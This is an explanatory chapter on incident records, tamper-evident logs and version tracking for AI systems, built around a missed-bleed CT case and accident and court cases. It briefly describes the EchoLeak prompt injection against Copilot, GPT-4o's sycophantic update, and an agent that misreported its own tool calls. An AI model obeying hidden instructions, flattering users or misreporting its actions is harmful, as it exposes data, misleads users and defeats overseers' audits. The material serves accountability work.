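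In 2017 the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should have a recorder too, which they called an ethical black box. They called it ethical because they thought it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot (one that interacts directly with people) without one. Winfield and colleagues later turned the idea into a draft standard. The recorder stores sensor data, the robot's commands to its motors, the positions the motors actually reach, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. By comparing the commands with the positions, an investigator can tell a bad decision from a good one that the robot carried out badly.

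Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues also want robots to use the stored data to answer users who ask, "Why did you just do that?" They admit that this would break their rule, because the robot would have to read from its recorder.

Each entry includes both the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the two clocks differ. This precaution would matter in the CT case because the detector and the image viewer are separate products. If their clocks were ten seconds apart, the record could wrongly show that the radiologist opened the images before "no bleed" appeared.

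The draft requires very little, though. A robot's record must include its name, its manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person, but the version number, all the sensor readings and the decision itself are optional. A bleed detector could meet a similar standard without recording whether the old or the updated model read the scan.

A recorder of this kind supplements witness testimony. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, had volunteers act out an accident involving an exoskeleton, a wearable frame. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and combined their testimony with the recorder's log to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it.

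### The Tempe inquiry

The NTSB did the same after a real death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, with the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. Uber's equipment logged the driving system's data, filmed the road and the operator, and logged her use of a tablet that connected her to the system. Together, the recordings give this account of the last six seconds:

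| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
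| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so couldn't predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Investigators could not have learned any of this from the wreck or video. They needed a log of the intermediate classifications as well as the final action.

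The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log showed no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. The video showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, then looking down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The phone was out of the camera's view. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. Neither the video nor the streaming records alone could show that she was watching it.

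The forward-facing video could have misled the investigators. The pedestrian becomes visible in it about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that even an attentive driver would have had little chance to avoid the crash. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably farther than the video showed. In a police test, an officer driving the same car made out a colleague standing in for the pedestrian 637 feet before the point of impact, though the officer was driving at only 5 mph, which made the task easier. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

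The investigators were estimating d in the checking formula, the chance that a check would have caught the error, which they had to do by experiment because no recorder had captured it. A reviewer who opens the CT images in a quiet office a month later may also see more or less than the radiologist could see on her screen.

Almost all the data on the driving system came from Uber, the company under investigation. Volvo's own modules held only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, but the NTSB used this independent record to confirm that Uber's data on the car's motion were consistent with it. In the hospital, reviewers could likewise check the vendor's log and the image viewer's log against each other.

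The NTSB determines probable cause without assigning blame, and in this case the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. A log of the final seconds could not have shown that Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, or that it rarely reviewed its video for signs of distraction.

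Reviewers can use other parts of the record to judge whether the operator's trust in the system was reasonable. About 19 minutes before the crash, for example, the system disengaged and she took over within three seconds, so she had recent evidence that it sometimes required her to intervene.

### What an AI agent's record needs

The record of an AI agent has to cover more than that of a bleed detector, because an agent may take many steps and use several tools before anyone sees a result. Suppose the hospital also used an assistant that drafts radiology reports, and that it copied "no bleed" from last year's report into tonight's draft. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation, and sort the possible causes into three groups:

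- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model and its tools. The instructions might have encouraged the assistant to reuse earlier wording.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, including how the user described the task, which tools worked and what information was available. The search of the patient's file might have returned last year's report without its date.
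- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the job. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, make a bad choice or carry out a good choice badly. Here it treated an old finding as a new one. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error that most directly causes the harm. A reviewer who concluded only that the assistant had mixed up two scans would not know whether to rewrite its instructions or repair the search.

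To find out, the reviewer needs information of several kinds. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report, which many people may read, from more sensitive material that developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request:

| Information | Causes it helps to identify | In the report | Held for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All three groups | Redacted extracts, or parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
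| System documentation and access | Mainly system factors | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings that aren't sensitive | Training details, test results, a log of changes between versions, and access to the version that ran |
| Tool information | Contextual factors | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent asked the tool to do, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

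The activity logs include the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text doesn't always match how the model arrived at its output.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what is lost without such information. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. From public sources, the researchers could tell that Copilot's safeguards had failed to stop the attack, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better filtering might help in both cases.

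Several organisations have to cooperate to keep a record like this. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during its work and afterwards. The agent's developer should build the logging, including a view where users can inspect what the agent did for them. The organisation that deploys the agent should adapt the logging to its own setting and protect the logs. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their separate logs consistent.

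Pustozerova and colleagues ask for more detail because they are concerned with attacks. They would record everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, since an attacker may plant something there that causes harm much later. They would also record the chain of delegation, which shows which person or agent started an action and with whose permissions.

Several items on their list compare how the system was designed with what happened. An investigator should know how much autonomy the agent was supposed to have and how much it exercised, and which tools it could have used and which it did use. The same comparison would show whether the bleed detector, which was designed only to advise, had in practice been making the decisions.

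### A sample record for the CT case

The table below applies these lessons to the record of the 02:10 scan. Where the case does not include what the radiologist did or saw, the table describes the kind of entry the software should make.

| Field | Entry | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | One number that the detector, viewer and reporting software all use | Which entries belong to this scan? |
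| Input | Link to the exact images in the hospital's archive | What did the system receive? |
| Model version | Unique identifier of the updated model, in use for nine days | Which system was it? |
| Configuration | Threshold for reporting a bleed, and version of the image-preparation software | Which system was it, and with what settings? |
| Output | "No bleed", score 0.96 | What did the system put out? |
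| Marked region | None, because the detector found no suspected bleed and stopped | What did the system put out? |
| Time of display | 02:10:00 | When did the output appear? |
| Clock difference | Measured gap between the detector's clock and the viewer's | In what order did things happen? |
| Validation report | 1 in 1,000 "no bleed" results wrong, for the previous version; no report for this one | How reliable did the vendor and hospital know it to be? |
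| Notices about the update | Sender, time, recipients, and who opened them | Who knew that the reliability might have changed? |
| Patient information | The referral as it stood at 02:10 | What did she know about the patient? |
| Screen | Layout, and any warning next to the result | What did she have in front of her? |
| Workload | Number and urgency of the scans waiting | What could she have checked in the time she had? |
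| First impression | Her finding before she saw the output, or "none entered" | Did she rely on the output at all? |
| Images opened | Time of opening, which images appeared and for how long, or "not opened" | What did she do before she signed? |
| Signature | 02:10:50, "no bleed", with any changes to the draft | What did she do, and when? |

Several entries are marked "none" or "not opened" rather than left blank, because a blank could mean either that nothing happened or that the recording failed. If the viewer's log had crashed that night, an empty field might make a careful radiologist look as if she had never opened the images.

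The entry on validation would also have been useful before the accident. Software could have compared the version in the report with the version in use and displayed the mismatch on the radiologist's screen. She would then have known that the 1 in 1,000 figure might be out of date, and the record would show that she had been shown the mismatch.

Software can fill in every field except her first impression, which she would have to enter before the result appeared. This would take a little time on every scan. A hospital might ask for it on only a random sample of scans, but then it would usually have no entry for the scan that went wrong.

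The division Ezell and colleagues propose works here too. An incident report for other hospitals could contain the version, the output, the score and the state of the validation report. The images, the referral and the log of what the radiologist looked at would stay with the hospital until an investigator had a reason to ask for them.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Regulators could fix a list of parameters for aircraft because every aircraft has an altitude, an airspeed and a heading. AI systems have much less in common. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open which data a robot's recorder should store, how often and over what period. The draft standard for robots partly resolved this in 2022 by making most fields optional. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues still listed as an open question which information should be mandatory and which optional.

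Part of the difficulty with agents is inherent. They combine tools, data and other agents as they go, so the circumstances of an accident may never have come up in testing, and nobody could have listed every relevant field in advance. But a bleed detector does the same job every night, so vendors and hospitals could agree on a list like the one above now, without waiting for a standard that also covers agents.

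AI logs can also hold more sensitive contents than flight recorders do. An aircraft's altitude isn't private, but an AI system's input may be a brain scan or a personal email. The closest equivalent in aviation is the cockpit voice recorder, which is the recorder that pilots objected to. Logging what agents do adds a security problem. Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to know which authentication tokens an agent used, since these show whose permissions it had. Such tokens can work like passwords, so a log that stored them in full would be worth stealing. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose trade secrets in the incident report. Their distinction between what a company logs and what it discloses reduces this risk, but it doesn't protect the secrets from someone who gets into the full log.

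An aircraft carries its recorders with it, and investigators who find them have both the pilots' conversation and the flight data. In the hospital, the records are split among several organizations. The vendor has the model and its test results, the hospital has the images and the referral, a third organization may have made the viewer, and the detector may run on a fourth's servers. Even in Tempe, where one car held most of the equipment, investigators needed data from Uber, Volvo and the streaming companies. The shared case number and the clock check allow someone to combine these records, provided that no organization has already deleted its part.

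The biggest difference from aviation is the number of events. Aviation accidents are rare and usually obvious, so a recorder can safely overwrite a flight that ended normally. A missed bleed looks like a correct "no bleed" until someone finds it, which may take hours or weeks, so a system that overwrites its records after any fixed period will lose some of the cases that matter. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it if an incident needs further investigation, and starting with a longer period where harm is more likely or would be more severe. The hospital could automate part of this by having its software lock an earlier "no bleed" record when a later scan or report contradicts it, before anyone opens an inquiry.

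The large number of events is also an advantage, because a hospital can use thousands of routine records to monitor the detector if somebody looks at them. An airline, by comparison, learns little about its crash risk from a month of normal flights.

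## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

The hospital and the vendor would hold nearly all of the record of the 02:10 scan, and a review could cost either of them a great deal. Before using the record, a reviewer has to decide whether to believe it. That depends on several properties, and a record can have any one of them without the others. In these examples the hospital and the vendor are the parties under review:

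| Property | Meaning | A record with this property and none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed it since the time of writing | Nobody has touched the vendor's log since 02:10. But it never covered the image viewer, and a wrong clock put the output at 02:20. |
| Completeness | It leaves nothing out | The hospital's log has an entry for every event that night. But a software fault gave some of them the wrong times, and a manager later reworded the notice about the update. |
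| Accuracy | Its entries were true at the time of writing | Every entry in the hospital's log was true that night. But the log doesn't cover the viewer, and someone has since changed the score from 0.96 to 0.99. |
| Independence | The party under review is not its only author | An outside company that monitors the hospital's network kept its own log. But it missed an hour of traffic, its clock was wrong, and an employee later tidied up the entries. |

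Cryptography can help a lot with integrity, but for the other three, people mostly have to test the software and compare its records with someone else's.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a record of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Finding two records with the same hash should be infeasible.

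In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash that depends on its own contents and on the previous entry's hash:

```
h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))
```

Here r(i) is the record in entry i and H is the hash function. A toy function is enough to show how this works: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new record, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the CT record has three entries. The detector displays a score of 0.96 (written as 96), the radiologist opens the images at 02:10:44 (44), and she signs at 02:10:50 (50). With a starting value of 1, the hashes are:

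```
h(1):  7 × 1  + 96 = 103, so 03
h(2):  7 × 3  + 44 = 65
h(3):  7 × 65 + 50 = 505, so 05
```

Six seconds is very little time to read a head CT. Suppose someone later changes the 44 to 14, so the record shows that she had 36 seconds. A reviewer who recalculates the second hash gets 7 × 3 + 14 = 35, but the file contains 65. Using 35 to calculate the third hash gives 95, but the file contains 05. Removing the second entry would also break the chain, because the third hash would then be 71 instead of 05.

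A two-digit hash has only 100 possible values, so some changes would go unnoticed by chance. SHA-256 has about 10^77.

A chain alone shows only that a file is consistent with itself. If the hospital keeps both the records and the hashes, a reviewer needs a copy of at least one hash from someone outside the hospital. With a real hash function, an outsider who wrote down the final hash that morning could later confirm that all three entries were original.

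### Merkle trees, time stamps and deposits

The hospital can't hand its patients' records to an outsider every night, but it can hand over a hash. A Merkle tree reduces a whole batch of records to one hash, called the root. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four records, then:

```
root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )
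```

To prove that the second record was in the batch, the hospital discloses that record with a and H(c, d). The reviewer computes b from the record, uses the disclosed hashes to compute the root, and compares the result with the root the outsider holds. The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. For the 3,704 negative results of the best detector in the Stockholm study, 12 hashes would be enough, and the hospital would not have to show the reviewer any other patient's record.

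The outsider can be a time-stamping authority, which signs the hash together with its arrival time. This proves that the record existed by then, but not that the events in it happened at the times recorded. The hospital could instead use a transparency log (a public list that accepts additions but no changes) or a public blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly).

In the CT case, the time the hospital deposits the root matters more than the place. Depositing it at 03:00 would commit the hospital to the entries as they stood before anyone knew about the bleed and had a reason to alter them. If the hospital waited a week, the root would cover whatever was in the file by then, including any alterations.

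Even a prompt deposit can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, or correct an entry that was already wrong when the software sealed it. If the viewer's clock ran ten seconds fast, the chain will preserve the wrong time. People can find a missing entry only by comparing the log with something outside it. If the image archive holds 61 head scans from that night and the detector's log has 60 results, someone has to explain the difference.

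### Two recorders for AI agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes logging software for AI agents that take thousands of steps, including cases where the company running an agent may want to rewrite the agent's history. The software chains the agent's actions together, groups every 100 actions into a Merkle tree and posts the tree's root to a public blockchain. Each root also depends on the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The contents of the log stay off the blockchain.

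They added these layers one at a time and tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The table gives the share of changes that each version detected:

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With roots on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
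| Second, conflicting version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only changes to the last entry, because in this design each entry protects the one before it. The bottom row matters most when two organisations disagree, because each can produce an internally consistent log, and nobody can tell which is the original without a hash from outside.

The perfect scores mainly confirm that the code works, because they follow from the mathematics of hashing. The time, storage and money required are more informative. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the software had to prepare and sign a root for posting. Bindschaedler and colleagues combined measured resource use with assumed prices to estimate that posting roots for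 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At the lower price, a hospital could deposit a root every hour for about $20 a year.

A hospital probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for parties who have not agreed in advance on a neutral outsider, and accept that a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for those who have. A hospital and its vendor already have a contract and could name an authority in it. The experiments did not compare the blockchain with such alternatives.

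The recorder can protect only the events that reach it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. A hash also can't restore a lost record. If the hospital deleted the entry for the 02:10 scan and had no other copy, the deposited root would show that a log had existed but not what was in it.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) deals more directly with accuracy and completeness. In its Agent Execution Record, the agent writes its own account of each step, including why it took the step and what it concluded. Separate programs record the agent's tool calls, commands and file changes as they happen, in logs the agent can read but can't alter.

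Afterwards a script compares the two records. It looks for actions that appear in only one of them, then checks whether the tool names and inputs match. From this it calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which breaks down into measures such as the share of calls the agent reported correctly, invented or left out. Vispute and Kadam give an example from their own deployment, in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. A hash chain would not have caught this error, because it would have preserved the false report exactly as the agent wrote it.

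A single score can hide an important error. An agent that misreports one step out of 200 might score close to 1, even if that step was the search that led to the harm, so a reviewer should ask for the list of mismatches. The comparison can confirm what the agent did, but not its stated reasons. The second set of logs is independent of the agent, but the same company may run both. Vispute and Kadam's preliminary analysis suggests that their records take up much less space than repeated snapshots of an agent's state. They say testing on varied workloads is ongoing, so it isn't yet clear how far a reviewer can rely on a high score.

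### Audit as the production of evidence

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that audit records should have a fixed structure, be complete and tamper-evident, and remain useful when some of them are missing. This is because audit records, like event records, are for outsiders, who may arrive long afterwards and get only some of the records. Tallam therefore considers it a mistake to treat an audit record as an ordinary log with a compliance label, as many companies do.

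A hash chain alone does not meet the last requirement. A reviewer should be able to use whatever records are available to work out the limits of what the system could have done, and each additional record should narrow those limits or leave them unchanged. Every record has to make sense on its own and identify related records, so the reviewer knows which are missing. In 1,000 simulated workflows, Tallam's method never ruled out an action that had happened. Nobody edits a sealed record, even to fix a mistake. Corrections go in a new record that refers to the old one, and the reviewer sees both.

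Tallam's system writes a record whenever it decides whether an agent may act. Tallam calls these records "complete by construction", which is true provided that every action goes through the system. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't assume that every action will, so they don't promise completeness.

When a person takes part in a decision, the system's record of it may be incomplete. A radiologist, for example, might have looked at the scan on another workstation or asked a colleague about it over the phone. Recorders in the detection software and the image viewer would have no entry for either, so a reviewer would have to ask her.

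### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a Florida crash shows what can happen when the company whose system is in doubt also holds the records. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. According to Carrier Management (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

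The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) concerns a dispute over crash data in a lawsuit that Benavides's estate and Angulo brought against Tesla. They wanted the "snapshot", a package of data that the car's computer puts together after a crash and sends to the company. Tesla can use it to make a video of what the car's systems detected and did.

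The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had found camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot. It had searched its indexes under two identifiers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had possessed the data from the start.

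The plaintiffs said Tesla had persuaded a police investigator not to ask for the snapshot, and that someone had tried to delete it from Tesla's servers. They asked the judge to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, and pointed out that the plaintiffs had received everything well before the trial. Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information". She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related costs.

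After the trial, Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) accused the company of deliberate concealment, which went further than Judge Bloom had. It quotes the police investigator's testimony that a Tesla lawyer told him what to write in his request for data. In a motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted, and that the court had found no cover-up. That last claim is a little too strong, because Bloom found too little evidence of intent but did not rule it out.

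In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) reports that the appeal was still pending in July 2026, and that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages.

This dispute arose because Tesla's disclosure was incomplete, which a hash chain would not have prevented. The snapshot on Tesla's servers could have passed every integrity check while Tesla was telling the court that it had no such file. The plaintiffs could prove the omission only because the police had kept a second copy. According to Electrek, the car's computer also held the file's checksum (a short value computed from its contents), its address on Tesla's server, and evidence that the server had acknowledged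 the upload. The hospital's systems could keep similar receipts, so that if the viewer sent its log to the vendor, a reviewer would know what to ask the vendor for.

The data were also relevant to whether McGee's trust in Autopilot was reasonable. Electrek reports that the recovered logs contained no alert telling him to take over immediately, although the map data marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. Tesla says he ignored the alerts the car gave that night and had never read the manual. Both accounts could be true, because a car can give several kinds of alert. A reviewer would need the log to tell which ones he received and when.

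### The Post Office Horizon cases

The people whom the British Post Office prosecuted had no second copy of the accounting records to check. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract. It prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters and other branch staff for offences such as theft and false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted, including in cases brought by other prosecutors.

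The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and that the losses came from dishonesty or mistakes in the branches. The sub-postmasters said the software had shown shortfalls that didn't exist. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have settled the matter.

English law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. The courts then presumed, under common law, that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This makes sense for routine records such as phone bills, which rarely need an engineer's testimony. But in the Horizon cases, it left defendants to find faults in a system they couldn't inspect.

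In *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case with 555 claimants, the High Court found in 2019 that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon properly. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The legal presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it.

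The main problem with Horizon's records was that they were inaccurate. If the sub-postmasters had held hashes of their own accounts, they could have detected later changes to old entries. But the record of a shortfall created by a bug would have matched its hash just as the record of a real one would. To expose the bugs, they needed Fujitsu's records of known errors and an independent count of the money.

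The same presumption could hurt the radiologist. If the viewer's log lists the images as "not opened", a reviewer who assumes that the software worked will conclude that she signed without looking. She can't be expected to find a fault in a program whose code and error reports she has never seen. The hospital and the viewer's manufacturer can produce the list of known faults, the results of the clock checks and the names of everyone able to change the log. A reviewer should ask for these before holding the entry against her.

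## Which model gave the output, and whether it can be run again

A log can be complete, accurate and sealed but record only "bleed detector: no bleed, 0.96". A reviewer can't tell from that entry whether the old model or the updated one processed the scan. The radiologist saw the output of one set of weights in one configuration, and a product name identifies neither. If someone kept the weights and the configuration, an investigator may also be able to run the system again on the same scan.

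### Names that change their meaning

Companies that build on a language model usually reach it over the internet and request it by name. Some names always refer to the same weights, but others are aliases that the provider can point to a different model at any time. OpenAI introduced the alias "chat-latest" on May 28, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed it to a newer model on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24. An undated log entry naming "chat-latest" could therefore refer to any of five models.

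Two model names from the same provider can look alike but work differently. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is the name of one fixed model. An alias may not switch to a new version on the day that version is released. Anthropic's older guidance said the company typically moved aliases within a week of a release, so the release date alone isn't enough to identify which version gave an output.

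Fixed weights don't guarantee the same output either, because the configuration around them can change. Anthropic warns that it sometimes updates the software that routes requests, screens them for safety or selects the words of a reply, and that this can slightly change how a model behaves under the same name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. A bleed detector's output can likewise change if the software that prepares its images changes.

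OpenAI once offered a partial remedy, a "system fingerprint" that came with each reply. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), now archived, defines it as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced the reply. If the fingerprint changed, the customer knew that something was different, but not what.

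The vendor of a bleed detector could do much the same with one hash, calculated from the weights, the reporting threshold and the image-preparation software. Each log entry would include the hash, and the vendor would keep a list of what went into it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people used in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. Within a week, the same product name covered all of the following:

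| Time of use | What the user was dealing with |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | The old version, except for a small group who were testing the new one |
| April 24 and 25 | Either version, as OpenAI rolled out the update |
| April 26 to late on April 27 | The new version |
| Late on April 27 to April 28 | The new version, with changed standing instructions |
| April 28 to about April 29 | Either version, as OpenAI restored the old one |
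| After that | The old version |

The date is enough to identify the model for some of these periods, but not for the rollout and the withdrawal, when two people could have reached different versions in the same minute. Only an identifier stored with each reply would show which version produced it.

Suppose someone resigned from her job on April 26 after ChatGPT praised her business plan. She had learned how far to trust its praise entirely from the old version, and nobody had told her about the new one. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, but some of its expert testers had said that the new version "felt" slightly off, and none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Before judging her trust or OpenAI's part in it, a reviewer would have to establish that the new version wrote her reply.

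### A trail of changes and approvals

The version identifier in a log entry leads nowhere unless someone also recorded what that version was and who had allowed it into use. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single running log for the whole life of a system, from the choice of a base model through training, testing and deployment to incidents. They noticed that organisations often have the technical half of this history in their development tools, while the human decisions are scattered over emails and tickets. In their design, those decisions are entries in the same log:

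- An approval allows something, such as using a dataset or putting a version into service.
- A waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An attestation is a statement that someone vouches for, for example that the testing was complete.

Each of these entries lists the person responsible, the reasons, the versions it applies to and any conditions. Small programs add the technical entries automatically whenever someone trains, tests, deploys or reconfigures a model. All entries use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so a reviewer can find every entry about one version and put them in order.

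Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bank. It takes a base model from an outside provider, trains it further on its own customer-service transcripts and uses it to answer questions about mortgages. A committee approves the base model and the transcripts, and the bank offers the chatbot to some of its customers. Months later, a customer complains that the chatbot steered him towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable for his income. The bank's investigators can turn to these entries:

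| Question | Entry in the trail |
|---|---|
| Which version was live when he asked? | Deployment completed |
| Was he in the group of customers it was meant for? | Rollout changed |
| What instructions, settings and product data did it have? | Serving configuration changed |
| How had it done in tests before the launch? | Evaluation |
| Who let it go live, and on what conditions? | Approval or waiver |

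The last row can matter most for judging reliance. If a manager signed a waiver to launch the chatbot before anyone tested it on low-income customers, the bank knew about that gap and the customer didn't. Ojewale and colleagues stress that the trail shows the order of events but not what caused them, so the bank would still have to read the conversation and interview staff to work out why he got that answer.

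The provider of the base model is unlikely to hand over its own logs. One proposal is for the provider to publish a signed pointer to an entry in its log, along with a few harmless details such as the version identifier and a hash of the model file. The bank copies the pointer into its own trail. If a court later orders the provider to produce the entry or the file, investigators can check that they have received the right one.

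Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library that implements part of the design. It connects to common tools for training and serving models, and has a command for entering approvals, waivers and attestations by hand. For each use of the model it stores hashes of the request and the reply, with at most a short preview, so the bank would have to keep the conversations elsewhere. It has no encryption or access controls, and it keeps its hash chain in the same file as the records, so an outside deposit is necessary. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research how auditors would use such a trail and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour.

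### Why the same input can give different outputs

An investigator who knows the version and configuration may want to replay the event, but a replay can't replace a recorded output, which is evidence of what the system produced on that occasion. A replay is a new run, and with language models it often produces different text.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time.

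Running the same model on the same input often doesn't give the same output, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up a great many numbers for every token, and the order can differ between runs. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can reverse their ranking. Since the model builds on what it has already written, everything after that point may change too.

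In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large open model gave 80 different replies when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common reply appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

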